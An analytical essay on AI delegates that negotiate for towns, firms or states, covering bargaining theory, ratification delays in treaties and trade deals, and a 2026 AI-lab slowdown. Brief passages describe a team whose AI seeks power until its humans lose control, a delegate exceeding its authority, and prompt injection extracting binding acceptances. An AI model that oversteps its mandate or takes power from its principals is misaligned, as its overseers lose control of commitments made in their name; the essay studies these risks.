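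They also don't show that watching and interrupting a delegate could replace approval of those agreements. Interrupting works when there is time to step in and the damage can be repaired. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. A delegate's acceptance of a binding pact is also irreversible, because stopping the delegate afterwards doesn't release the town.

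### Leaving the field to others

A town that keeps the final decision may lose out to towns that don't, however good its reasons. Kulveit and colleagues concede that rules limiting AI's influence usually sacrifice something valuable, which gives people an incentive to get around them. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they also want developers to build AI delegates that represent people faithfully and remain competitive.

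In the discussion of the paper, one participant illustrated the problem with two teams of humans and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end survives. The participant predicted that Team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

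Greenblatt answered that Team B would lose almost nothing if its AI were already loyal. The AI could pursue power just as Team A's does and leave the humans to decide what to do with it afterwards, so Team B would have nearly a 50 percent chance of winning. Team B would lose more if it first had to make its AI loyal. Greenblatt supposed that Team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and needs one month for work that succeeds half the time. Team B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance, and the work succeeds, so its overall chance is one in six.

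However, Team B gets its nearly even odds by giving up some human control. Its people decide how to use the winnings, but until then their AI has almost unlimited authority. A team that wanted to approve each important agreement would still be slower than Team A, and how much slower would depend on the number of such agreements.

Critch's answer is a bargain among the boards. Team A's victory is worth little to its people if they have lost control of their side, so both teams would do better under an agreement that kept humans in charge of each. The agreement could let delegates act freely where mistakes are easy to reverse, and require a human decision only for commitments that are hard to undo. That would slow each team much less than requiring human approval for every step, so each would have less reason to cheat.

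The rivals would still need a way to check that people were really making the decisions. They would also need to reach the agreement early, while their boards still hold check-ins and know enough about their companies to negotiate such limits. A board that gave up its check-ins years ago might have to ask its automated chief executive what it could safely promise.

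## Whether a negotiator with less authority gets better or worse agreements

Bargaining theorists have long argued that a delegate's limited authority can be an advantage, although people who disagree about human approval mostly treat it as a handicap that a town accepts to stay in control. Nobody can talk a delegate into paying 4 if it has no power to pay more than 3. But the neighbouring towns can limit their delegates in the same way, and then there may be no pact for any of them.

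### The buyer who can't pay more

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain power over the other side by visibly giving up some freedom. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he gives the example of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer who claims a limit of $16,000, so the buyer makes the limit real by signing an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Paying $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001, more than the house is worth, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

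Using an agent can have the same effect as the bet. Suppose the buyer is acting for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this is in the same position as one who knows about the bet. For this to work, the instructions have to be hard to change, and the seller has to know that they are. If the seller could telephone the directors, the bargaining would move to them.

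The river town breaks even at a cost of 5 but lets its delegate accept no more than 3. If the neighbours know only the break-even point, they can press for a cost just below 5. If they know about the cap and that the council won't meet before the deadline, they can't usefully ask for more than 3. The town therefore has good reason to publish the cap and keep its break-even point secret.

Saying "I'm not authorised to do that" may work better for some users of AI delegates than for others. It isn't very convincing from the delegate of a brewery whose director can answer its message within a minute. It is more convincing from the delegate of a council that by law must vote at a monthly public meeting.

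Limiting what negotiators may discuss can also help. Schelling describes two countries bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars, where one might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff out of spite. The threat is useless if the other country's negotiators have no instructions to discuss anything else. But a narrow agenda can rule out useful trades. In another of Schelling's examples, two neighbours each think a scout troop is worth eight hours a week of their own time, but running it takes one person ten hours, so neither will do it alone. One could run the troop in return for five hours of gardening from the other, but they can't agree to this if they may discuss only the troop.

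### When both sides set a floor

Suppose two principals send delegates to divide 100, and both sides get nothing if the delegates fail to agree. Assume that if neither delegate has any limits, they split it evenly. If one principal orders its delegate to accept no less than 60, and the other side knows the order is final, the other side will accept 40 because it prefers that to nothing. If both principals give this order, there is no deal, because they would need 120 between them. The table shows what a principal gets in each case.

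| | The other delegate has no floor | The other delegate has a floor of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Own delegate has no floor | 50 | 40 |
| Own delegate has a floor of 60 | 60 | 0 |

A principal does better by setting a floor if it expects the other side to leave its delegate free, and by not setting one if it expects the other side to set a floor. If they have to choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each sets a floor with a probability of 20 percent, which leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Each then averages 48, slightly less than the 50 they would get if floors were impossible. If the floors are raised to 80, each principal sets one 60 percent of the time, talks fail 36 percent of the time, and the average falls to 32. Both would gain from a rule against floors, though each would prefer a rule that bound only the other.

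Schelling described this danger with two people who bargain by letter. If each offer binds its writer once signed, their letters may cross in the post and commit them to incompatible prices. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, reaches a more hopeful result by letting bargainers back down at a penalty. In that model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, although there are other equilibria with delay. This suggests that a floor is less dangerous if the principal can still remove it, even if doing so carries a penalty.

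AI systems that serve nobody could have the same problem. If such a system can rewrite itself in a way that others can inspect, it can make itself unable to concede. With no council to consult, it could agree quickly, but it could also quickly commit itself to a demand that others can't meet.

### Putnam's two tables

Schelling's buyer chooses to be constrained, but many negotiators have no choice. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam pictured a national leader playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with parliament, ministries and interest groups at home. A side's "win-set" contains every agreement that would pass a yes-or-no vote at home. The two sides can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

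Suppose sides X and Y are again dividing 100. Each would ratify any deal that gives it at least 30, so X's share can be anything from 30 to 70. Y then requires a two-thirds majority in its parliament, which raises its minimum to 50. X can now get only 30 to 50, which is good for Y. But if Y goes on to require unanimity, its minimum rises to 75. That leaves X with at most 25, which is less than it would ratify, so no deal is possible. The idea that hawkish constituents at home can help a negotiator abroad is named after Schelling, and Humphreys describes it as a well-known conjecture.

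Haller and Holden's formal study *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (1997) found that a group can strengthen its position by requiring more than a simple majority to ratify an agreement. Suppose a town is negotiating a pact with its neighbours, and the highest costs its nine council members would accept are 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 9. A cost of 5 gets five votes, enough for a simple majority. If the rules require six votes, the town can't accept a cost above 4, and if they require all nine, it can't accept a cost above 1, so the neighbours have to ask for less or do without the pact.

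Small win-sets also make promises less reliable. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator means to keep a promise but can't get it ratified. Outsiders may struggle to tell this from cheating, and a negotiator who has changed their mind may blame parliament. Putnam notes that if negotiators knew the win-sets for certain, they would never bring home a text that was bound to fail. If AI let the neighbours predict votes that well too, a delegate would find it harder to exaggerate how hostile its council was.

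Instructions fixed in advance can rule out deals that the council would have approved. Putnam shows this with a divided electorate, and the same proportions work for a council of 20. Nine councillors want to cut water use in summer and prefer no pact to a winter cut. Nine others want a winter cut and prefer no pact to a summer one. The last two prefer winter but would accept either. Either plan would beat having no pact by 11 votes to 9. But if the council must put one plan in its delegate's instructions, it picks winter, and the delegate must refuse a summer cut even if the neighbours will agree to nothing else. A council that waits to vote on a finished text can approve either plan. In this case, a mandate with ratification allows more agreements than a bounded mandate, even though the delegate has less power to sign.

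### What a fixed price wastes

A rigid mandate can waste gains even if only one side has one, because negotiators rarely know what the other side would accept. Suppose a seller can supply an item at no cost, and its value to the buyer, which only the buyer knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the sale always went ahead, their combined gain would average 50.

The seller sends a delegate who has authority to sell only at one price, *p*. The buyer accepts if the item is worth more than *p* to them, which happens with probability 1 − *p*/100. The seller's average income is *p*(1 − *p*/100), which is highest at a price of 50. The seller then earns 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Buyers who accept value the item at 75 on average, and half of buyers accept, so total gains average 37.5. The seller gets 25 of this and the buyer 12.5. The remaining 12.5 of the possible 50 is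 lost because half the sales fail, even though a buyer who values the item at 20, for example, would have paid 10.

A seller can do better by forbidding its delegate to cut the price after a refusal. Suppose the delegate first asks for 50. If everyone who values the item at more than 50 bought it then, the best second price would be 25. But a buyer who values it at 60 can work this out, and would rather wait and gain 35 than pay 50 and gain 10. The faster a seller can make new offers, the less buyers lose by waiting, and the closer its price falls to the lowest value any buyer might have, which here is zero. Economists call the extreme case the Coase conjecture. AI delegates can make new offers almost instantly, so a seller might have even more reason to forbid its delegate to lower the price.

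Better information would help more than broader authority. If the buyer's delegate could prove what the item was worth to its principal, the two sides could split the gains equally. The seller would still average 25, and the buyer's average would double to 25. No buyer would do worse than under the fixed price. Without proof, though, every buyer would claim a low value.

### Talking without the power to agree

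Schelling deliberately set aside the part of bargaining in which people look for terms that are better for everyone. Roger Fisher and Wayne Davis gave that part more weight in "Authority of an Agent: When Is Less Better?", a chapter in Mnookin and Susskind's *Negotiating on Behalf of Others* (1999). They argued that an agent should start talks with no power to make binding commitments on matters of substance. An agent who can't commit anyone can discuss an idea without conceding anything, so both sides explore more freely. They advised principals to tell the agent their interests and priorities, let the agent organise the talks, and widen the agent's authority as the principals learn more about the other side.

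Fisher and Davis mean something different by "less authority" than Schelling does in his essay. Schelling's buyer can sign a contract, but only at $16,000 or below. Fisher and Davis's agent can't sign anything, but can discuss any price, or renting the house instead. A strict limit on what a negotiator may sign can win a larger share of a known gain, whereas freedom to explore options without signing can help the parties find a larger gain.

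Danny Ertel, who advises companies on negotiation, makes a similar case in *Why Big Companies Struggle to Negotiate Great Deals* (2026). Companies often worry that their negotiators will give too much away to close a deal, so they set narrow limits. The negotiators then have to ask permission for each further concession. A global consulting firm tried to speed this up by approving certain concessions in advance, but attached so many conditions that, according to one lead negotiator, nobody ever won a deal within them. Departments also tend to inflate their minimum terms when asked for them in advance, because they expect to have to make concessions later.

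Ertel would give negotiators in complex deals no power to commit their company. In one of Ertel's cases, a technology company was renewing a $180 million contract with a much larger partner. Its executives negotiated, but only the board could approve the result. The executives asked the board to let them explore several kinds of deal and talk to a rival of the company without promising it anything, rather than asking for the worst terms it would accept. The rival turned out to be a serious alternative, and the company's new deal with its original partner was worth nearly $1 billion. Ertel's cases come from clients and have no comparison group, and having another possible partner probably helped this company at least as much as the kind of mandate its executives had.

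For routine deals, Ertel recommends standard terms and quick decisions. Walmart and Maersk have used AI negotiators mainly for small supply contracts, many of which nobody would otherwise have negotiated, so almost any bargaining was an improvement.

An exploratory mandate also limits the damage from prompt injection, because a counterparty can't get a binding acceptance from a delegate it knows has no power to give one.

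Negotiators can also use limited authority to stall. The Program on Negotiation warns in *In Negotiation, How Much Authority Do They Have?* of counterparts who reveal at the end of talks that they need approval from above, then return with new demands. Courts have made rules against this. Florida, for example, requires parties in court-ordered mediation to send someone with full authority to settle without further consultation, as Peters explains in *Just Say No* (2008). Peters wants negotiators in these mediations to stop claiming limited authority, particularly over money, and instead refuse offers they don't like.

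Florida's rule is compatible with Fisher and Davis's advice because they apply at different stages of negotiation. By the time a court orders mediation, the parties have a defined dispute and often only one meeting to settle it, so a delegate without authority wastes that meeting. In early talks on a river pact, nobody yet knows the possible terms, so a delegate gains little from the power to accept them.

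Direct evidence is limited. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (1992) found that a property sold for more when an agent took part, but talks failed more often. This fits the trade-off that Schelling and Putnam describe. However, the study compared having an agent with having no intermediary, rather than comparing agents with more or less authority.

### Whether the other side can see the mandate

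Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate, or a delegate's instructions, partly for the effect on the other side. It doesn't always lead to tougher demands. Suppose two towns share an underground reservoir. If both hold back from pumping, each gets 99. If one pumps hard while the other holds back, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both pump hard, each gets 1. Whatever its neighbour does, a town gains 1 by pumping hard, so if the towns decide separately, both pump hard and each gets 1 instead of 99.

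Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that delegates may reach cooperative results in games like this when everyone can see their contracts. Each town could promise its delegate a bonus only if the town gets at least 99. If both delegates hold back, both get their bonuses, and neither can earn more by pumping. If one town openly rewrites its contract to reward a result of 100, the other delegate sees that it will lose its bonus whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep holding back. The first town therefore can't count on getting 100.

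This depends on the contracts being visible. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that if principals could easily get their agents to do whatever they wanted, hiring them under contracts outsiders can't see led to the same equilibria as the principals playing the game themselves. Some commitment may survive if a contract also has to address a conflict between principal and agent. But in the reservoir game, a town could show its neighbour one contract and secretly give its delegate another, and the neighbour would expect this.

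Hidden floors don't work well either. If the other side doesn't know about a floor of 60, it may offer an even split and walk away when the delegate refuses. Announcing the floor isn't enough, since any delegate can claim to have one.

AI delegates could make mandates easier to verify, for instance by showing the other side a digitally signed copy. But a signature proves only what the town authorised when it signed. The town could change the mandate afterwards or send private instructions through another channel. To influence the neighbours, the town has to convince them that it won't change the mandate during the talks. That conflicts with its wish to be able to correct or stop its delegate at any time. Some researchers are looking for "safe Pareto improvements", instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

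### A principal who may step in

A principal's power to take over from a delegate affects talks even if the principal rarely uses it. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a president who decides in each round whether to send a diplomat or negotiate in person. The diplomat knows how burdensome an agreement would be, but the president doesn't. The foreign government makes all the offers. The diplomat wants credit for the agreement and gets nothing if the president makes it instead.

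In some equilibria, the two sides agree immediately. In others, the foreign government starts with an offer that the diplomat will accept only if the cost is low. If the diplomat refuses, the offers rise gradually until the diplomat accepts one or the president steps in. The president accepts at once, but the foreign government has to offer more than the diplomat would have required at that point. The foreign government is therefore equally willing to make the diplomat an acceptable offer or to wait for the president, which causes the delay.

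Using the diplomat helps the president early in the talks, but the advantage disappears if they drag on. The president would also do better by promising to give up the right to step in and leave the diplomat in charge permanently, but cannot make that promise binding.

It's unclear how much of this applies to AI delegates. The delay in Kosterina's model also depends on a conflict of interest in which the diplomat is sometimes more and sometimes less eager to agree than the president. An intent-aligned delegate wouldn't care who got the credit, so this cause of delay might shrink. But neighbours who thought the council would be easier to deal with than its delegate could still delay in the hope of bargaining with the council. A council could discourage this by refusing to bargain directly and voting only on texts its delegate recommends.

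### Loyal delegates and bad results

None of this shows how well principals would do if they gave perfectly loyal delegates full authority. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) addresses that question with a model in which each principal has one delegate and only the delegates act. It separates control, which concerns a delegate and its own principal, from cooperation, which concerns the delegates as a group. Control and cooperation each have one measure of alignment and one of capability, all running from 0 to 1.

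Individual alignment compares a delegate's preferences with its principal's, after putting both on a common scale. The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Individual capability is the share of the available benefit that the delegate secures, given what the others do. Suppose the delegate could have got 20 at worst and 70 at best. If it gets 60, it has secured 40 of a possible 50 and scores 0.8.

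Collective alignment measures how closely each delegate's preferences match the welfare of the whole group, giving more weight to delegates with more at stake. Collective capability measures how far the delegates get beyond the worst result they could reach if each pursued its own interest. In the reservoir game, that result is 1 each, and the best joint result is 99 each. If two otherwise perfectly capable delegates take turns pumping hard, they average 50 each, which is halfway between the two results, and score 0.5.

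The reservoir game also shows why perfect control isn't enough. Suppose each delegate wants exactly what its town wants and always makes the best reply to the other. Both delegates score 1 for individual alignment and individual capability, but they still pump hard, and each town gets 1 when it could have had 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such a game can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the principals' ideal and worst results, and almost that large even when the delegates' preferences are nearly identical.

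The delegates lack collective capability, which can come from communication, norms, institutions or commitments. If both could sign an enforceable contract to hold back, they would do so and get 99 each. If they can only talk, each still gains by breaking its word. This is a strong argument for giving delegates some power to commit their principals, though the towns could get the same result if the delegates drafted the contract and the councils signed it.

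Even perfect scores for control and collective capability don't guarantee the largest total gain for the principals. Suppose one pact would give two towns gains of 6 and 2, and another would give them 3 and 4. The first has the larger total, 8 against 7. But if the delegates' way of cooperating counts the second town's gains double, they will compare 10 with 11 and choose the second pact. Each delegate still ranks the pacts exactly as its town does, and neither town could do better without the other doing worse. Aligning each delegate with its own town doesn't settle how much weight the delegates should give each town when they cooperate.

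Sourbut and colleagues derive a limit on how far the principals' total welfare can fall below its best possible level, by adding up the losses from misaligned delegates, individual mistakes, poor cooperation and weighing the principals differently. Mistakes can do more harm than they would if a delegate acted alone. In some games, arbitrarily small errors by each delegate can move the group from its ideal result almost to its worst. But in simulations with about ten possible outcomes, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did, because coordinating in such small games was easy.

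### More than two parties

Kosterina's model and both numerical bargains (the division of 100 and the fixed-price sale) have only two sides. Putnam also builds the basic argument around two organisations, though each contains many voters. Sourbut and colleagues allow any number of principals, but they assume that nobody has to ratify what the delegates do, and they don't study how each principal's choice of delegate responds to the other principals' choices.

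With three or more parties, a tough mandate can leave a principal out of the agreement. Suppose any two of three breweries can run a joint project worth 100. If one insists on getting 60, the other two can run the project without it and get 50 each. A strict floor works best for a party that the others can't replace, like each town on the river.

When every party must agree to a pact, narrow mandates do more harm as the number of parties grows. Suppose delegates have 20 possible texts to choose from, and each principal's mandate has a 0.8 probability of allowing any given text, independently of the others. Delegates for two principals are almost certain to find a text that both mandates allow, and delegates for ten still have a 90 percent chance of finding one that suits all ten. If all the principals narrow their mandates so that the probability drops to 0.6, delegates for two are still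 almost certain to find a text, but delegates for ten have only an 11 percent chance.

If just one of the ten towns narrows its mandate, the chance falls only from 90 to 81 percent. A town that expects to win noticeably better terms might accept that risk, and the other nine could reason the same way. The towns could avoid this by agreeing beforehand how narrow their mandates may be, but each council would have to approve that agreement too.

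## How much time human approval takes in treaties and trade deals

The United States has taken 18 months on average to go from launching trade talks with a country to signing an agreement, and another 27 months to bring it into force. If all 27 months were spent on approval, instant negotiation would make the whole process at most 1.7 times as fast. But the wait after signing has several causes, and a delegate with more authority could remove only some of them.

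Diplomats are the best-documented delegates with limited authority. Governments publish the dates on which they sign treaties and put them into force, so researchers can measure the time between the two.

### From instructions to entry into force

A government first tells its negotiators what to seek and what to refuse. They ask for new instructions when the talks move outside these limits. Once the two sides agree on a text, the negotiators often initial it to settle the wording without binding either side. Lawyers then check it, translators prepare the other language versions, and a minister or head of government signs.

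A state usually signs an important treaty first and consents to it later by ratifying it. The government normally needs its legislature's approval before ratifying. The treaty then enters into force on a date or after an event named in the text, such as the sixtieth ratification.

Some approval happens long before signing. The Dispatch describes US trade negotiators checking draft terms with their superiors and private interests at home, and closing chapters one by one as they get agreement. The 18 months before signing therefore include some approval time, and the 27 months after signing include time that governments spend changing their laws to match the agreement rather than approving it.

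### Investment treaties that waited for ratification

Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties from 1959 to 2007, involving 176 states. In each treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors. The contents are fairly uniform across treaties, so differences in how long ratification took probably depend more on the countries than on the texts.

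About half of the treaties took effect within two years of signing. Nearly 80 percent were in force by 2007, and more than 90 percent of those had taken effect within five years. But a treaty that France and Chad signed in 1960 still hadn't taken effect in 2007, and Brazil signed 14 in the 1990s without ratifying any.

Haftel and Thompson scored each country's legal hurdles from 0 to 3. A country scored 0 if the government needed no vote in the legislature, 1 if it needed a majority in one house, 2 if it needed majorities in two houses, and 3 if it needed a supermajority. They gave each treaty the higher of its two countries' scores, assuming that the country with more hurdles determines when the treaty takes effect. Their model predicts that almost all treaties with a score of 0 take effect within five years, compared with only about half of those with a score of 2.

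This is good evidence that approval requirements add time. The model accounts for the countries' economic size, how democratic they are and several other differences, and a version that also accounted for which treaties get signed gave similar results. But the model compares different countries, and those that require two votes may be slower for reasons nobody measured.

Politically closer countries also ratified faster. The model predicts that all pairs of countries with the most similar voting records at the United Nations ratify within 20 months, while it takes about 40 months for all pairs with clearly less similar records to ratify.

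When a partner fails to ratify, it usually surprises the negotiators. One US official told Haftel and Thompson that nobody could have anticipated Russian legislators' "unspecified concerns" about a 1992 treaty. Treaties took effect sooner when both countries had a good record of ratifying, and when both had large economies, since richer governments can afford more staff to study a partner's politics. An AI delegate without the power to sign might therefore still save time by working out, before the signing, which terms a foreign parliament would reject.

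Ratification also makes a treaty more credible, because a legislature's vote gives it support at home beyond the leader who signed it. Haftel and Thompson cite evidence that investment treaties attract foreign investment once they are in force, but have little effect when governments have only signed them. If AI delegates could bind states without a vote, investors might trust the resulting treaties less.

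### Congress and the wait after signing

The economists Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel collected the dates of US trade deals. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) charts their figures. The 20 entries appear to be partner countries rather than separate agreements, so one pact with Central America and the Dominican Republic seems to count six times.

About 60 percent of the total time for U.S. trade deals comes after signing. The deals with Colombia, Panama and South Korea raise the average because they waited years in Congress. Without them, the average total is about 37 months, and just over half of that still comes after signing. The wait has also grown. Sheng Lu Fashion's *When Will TPP Take Effect?* (2015), a blog post, puts it at 25.5 months for deals since 1985 and 48.8 months for those since 2006.

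The deals with Oman and Colombia had very different delays. The table gives the approximate number of months for each stage.

| Stage | Oman | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of talks to signing | 10 | 30 |
| Signing to approval by Congress | 8 | 59 |
| Approval by Congress to entry into force | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 45 | 96 |

If US negotiators had been able to bind their country to the Oman deal by signing it, they would have saved at most 8 of the 45 months, or 18 percent. Oman would still have had to bring its laws into line with the agreement. On the Colombia deal, they could have saved about 60 percent of the total time, but Congress had plenty of time to vote on that deal. Haftel and Thompson note that labour unions, environmental groups and industries facing competition from imports opposed all three of the stalled deals, and negotiators with authority to bind the country would have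 bypassed these opponents without changing their minds.

### Trade promotion authority

For much of the period since 1974, Congress has given presidents what is now called trade promotion authority. The latest version expired in 2021. Under this authority, Congress sets objectives for the talks and agrees to vote yes or no on the finished deal, by a deadline and without amendments. The president's negotiators still can't commit the country without that vote, but a foreign government can make its best offer without worrying that Congress will accept it and ask for more.

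The procedure doesn't guarantee speed. It covered all three of the stalled deals, but the House of Representatives voted to suspend the deadline for the Colombia deal after President George W. Bush sent it to Congress in April 2008. The procedure also covered the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which 12 countries signed in February 2016. Senator Orrin Hatch warned that day that it "can take years to get an agreement through Congress" (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016). Congress never voted on the agreement, and the United States withdrew a year after the signing.

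The fastest deal in Freund and McDaniel's data was with Jordan. It took four months to sign and 18 to take effect, and Congress approved it in 2001, when no trade promotion authority was in force. So an uncontroversial deal could move quickly without that authority, which didn't always keep controversial deals from stalling. It may still have helped some moderately controversial deals, and some countries may not have negotiated without it.

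Talks can also run late when no legislature is involved. In April 2025 the Trump administration paused new tariffs for 90 days and expected to conclude several trade deals in that time. It found that negotiations take longer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days*. The administration wasn't planning to put these deals to a vote in Congress, so the need for congressional approval can't explain the delay.

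### Wallonia and the trade deal with Canada

In the European Union, the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, authorise the European Commission to open trade talks and give it directives to negotiate within. The Council then decides whether to sign the deal, and the European Parliament must consent. If the deal covers matters partly under the member states' authority, each of them must also ratify it, which can involve nearly 40 national and regional parliaments.

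Talks on the EU's trade agreement with Canada began in 2009, and the two sides announced a finished text in September 2014. Legal checks and a rewrite of the rules on disputes with investors took until February 2016. On 14 October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, voted to withhold its consent. Belgium couldn't sign without Wallonia's consent, and the EU couldn't sign without Belgium. Wallonia gave way after two weeks of talks and some written clarifications, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October.

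The EU and Canada had planned to sign their trade agreement, CETA, on 27 October 2016, after more than seven years of work. The best-known hold-up in EU trade policy delayed the signing by three days. The longer delay was in ratification, which several member states still hadn't completed years after most of the agreement took effect provisionally in September 2017.

The EU left investment protection out of its trade agreement with Japan, so on the EU side only EU institutions had to approve it. The agreement took effect in February 2019, less than seven months after it was signed. Needing fewer approvals probably shortened the process, but the EU had also removed one of the subjects that had caused the most opposition to its deal with Canada.

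### Whether wider authority causes speed

Freund and McDaniel estimated that negotiating with a monarch cuts negotiating time by about half, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). Three of the four quickest deals were with Bahrain, Jordan and Oman, whose kings or sultan could make concessions with little interference. But these deals might have gone quickly whatever the countries' form of government, because their economies are small, their exports threatened few American producers, and the United States had strategic reasons to want the deals.

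Deals signed in a US presidential election year took about 40 percent less time than others. An election gives a president a reason to finish, though it doesn't increase the negotiators' authority. Freund also told a reporter, in a remark carried by gCaptain, that probably 20 percent of an agreement takes up 80 percent of the time, so much of the delay may come from a few points on which the two sides disagree.

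Averages for completed deals also leave out the failures. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, counted 35 preferential trade agreements that the United States and Canada had ratified since 1980, and 31 attempts that she treats as bargaining failures. If narrow mandates caused some of those failures, averages for completed deals understate how much they hinder negotiations.

A change in shipping law is better evidence that the approval rule itself matters. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had accepted it. States adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever took effect. Under the 1974 convention, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the states object, or states with at least half the world's merchant tonnage object. Most have taken effect within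 about two years.

The new rule very likely caused most of the improvement, since the subject and the organisation stayed the same. But states first had to ratify the 1974 convention, which took until 1980. The rule's success is therefore better evidence for letting delegates decide technical details within a treaty than for letting them conclude the treaty.

### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, also known as the BBNJ Agreement, protects marine life in waters outside any country's control. The dates in the table come from *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

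| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2023 | Governments adopt the text | |
| 20 September 2023 | The treaty opens for signature | 93 |
| 22 January 2024 | Palau becomes the first country to ratify | 124 |
| 19 September 2025 | The number of ratifications reaches 60 | 606 |
| 17 January 2026 | The treaty enters into force | 120 |

The whole process took 943 days, or about 31 months. Fixed waiting periods in the treaty took up 213 of those days, and states took the other 730 to ratify it. More than 60 states signed within the first week. If signatures had been enough to bind them, the treaty could have taken effect about two years sooner, though some governments would surely have been slower to sign.

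The share of the total time taken up by the 31 months after adoption depends on when one starts counting the negotiations. It is about an eighth if they lasted nearly two decades, as UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reports, and about a third if they lasted a little over five years, as Ackerson counts them in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*.

The treaty also needed only 60 ratifications, so no single country could hold it up as Wallonia held up the Canadian deal. It had 83 parties and 145 signatories when it took effect, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. If it had needed every signatory's approval, as the pact among the three river towns does, it would not yet have taken effect.

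### A slowdown that company heads could have ordered

On the morning of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must limit how fast they improve their models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). None of these executives needed a parliament's permission to slow development at their own companies.

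In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", presumably because of antitrust law, and would need government support. The last step he proposed was an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

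Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but largely leaves the companies to police themselves. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

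No binding pact to slow down appears to have followed by early December. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still outlining possible legislation, and it described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary and unilateral. The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

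ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from Trump among the obstacles. The companies could in theory slow down at any time, but each would risk losing ground to the others. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which suggests the law blocked only part of what the companies could do. Amodei also argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese projects, the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

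Some people, including David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, doubted that the companies meant it. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. If he is right, at least some of the endorsements were not offers to accept a limit.

AI delegates with open mandates could perhaps have drafted and signed a pact that same Saturday. But each company would still have needed a way to check that the others were complying. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for this, and evaluators need time to learn how a company works before they can tell whether it is complying. The delegates also couldn't have changed antitrust law or bound China.

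### Delays that more authority could remove

A delegate with more authority could save the most time on agreements that the principal would approve anyway. Many of the investment treaties that took two years to come into force were probably of this kind. Because these treaties are so similar, a legislature could approve a standard text once and let an AI delegate conclude it with any country on an agreed list. One vote would replace dozens, and negotiators would make fewer trips home for instructions, a delay that the treaty data don't measure.

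Governments could shorten other delays without giving AI delegates more authority or dropping any of the votes they now hold. AI systems could translate a text, check it for legal errors, draft the changes to national law that it requires and estimate how a parliament will vote. The 17 months between the announcement of the Canadian deal and its final text included a good deal of this work, as did Oman's 27 months of preparation.

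A delegate that can sign quickly won't remove delays caused by distrust, because a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating will want inspections before it gives anything up. Domestic opposition may also continue after signing. If an AI delegate had bound the United States to the Colombia deal in 2006, Congress would still have had to pass the laws to put it into practice, and members who opposed the deal could have blocked them.

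## Whether AI delegates stay within their mandates

An AI delegate with the power to sign agreements for a town can fail it in three ways. Suppose the council has authorised a cut in water use that costs the town up to 3 units. The delegate exceeds its authority if it agrees to a cost of 4. It misjudges what the town wants if it agrees to a summer cut at a cost of 3 when the councillors would much prefer a winter one. It bargains badly if it agrees to a cost of 3 when the neighbours would have accepted 2.

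A council that voted on every text would immediately notice a cost of 4, and somebody would surely object to the summer cut. But a cost of 3 would look fine, because the councillors had already called it acceptable and could not have known that 2 was possible.

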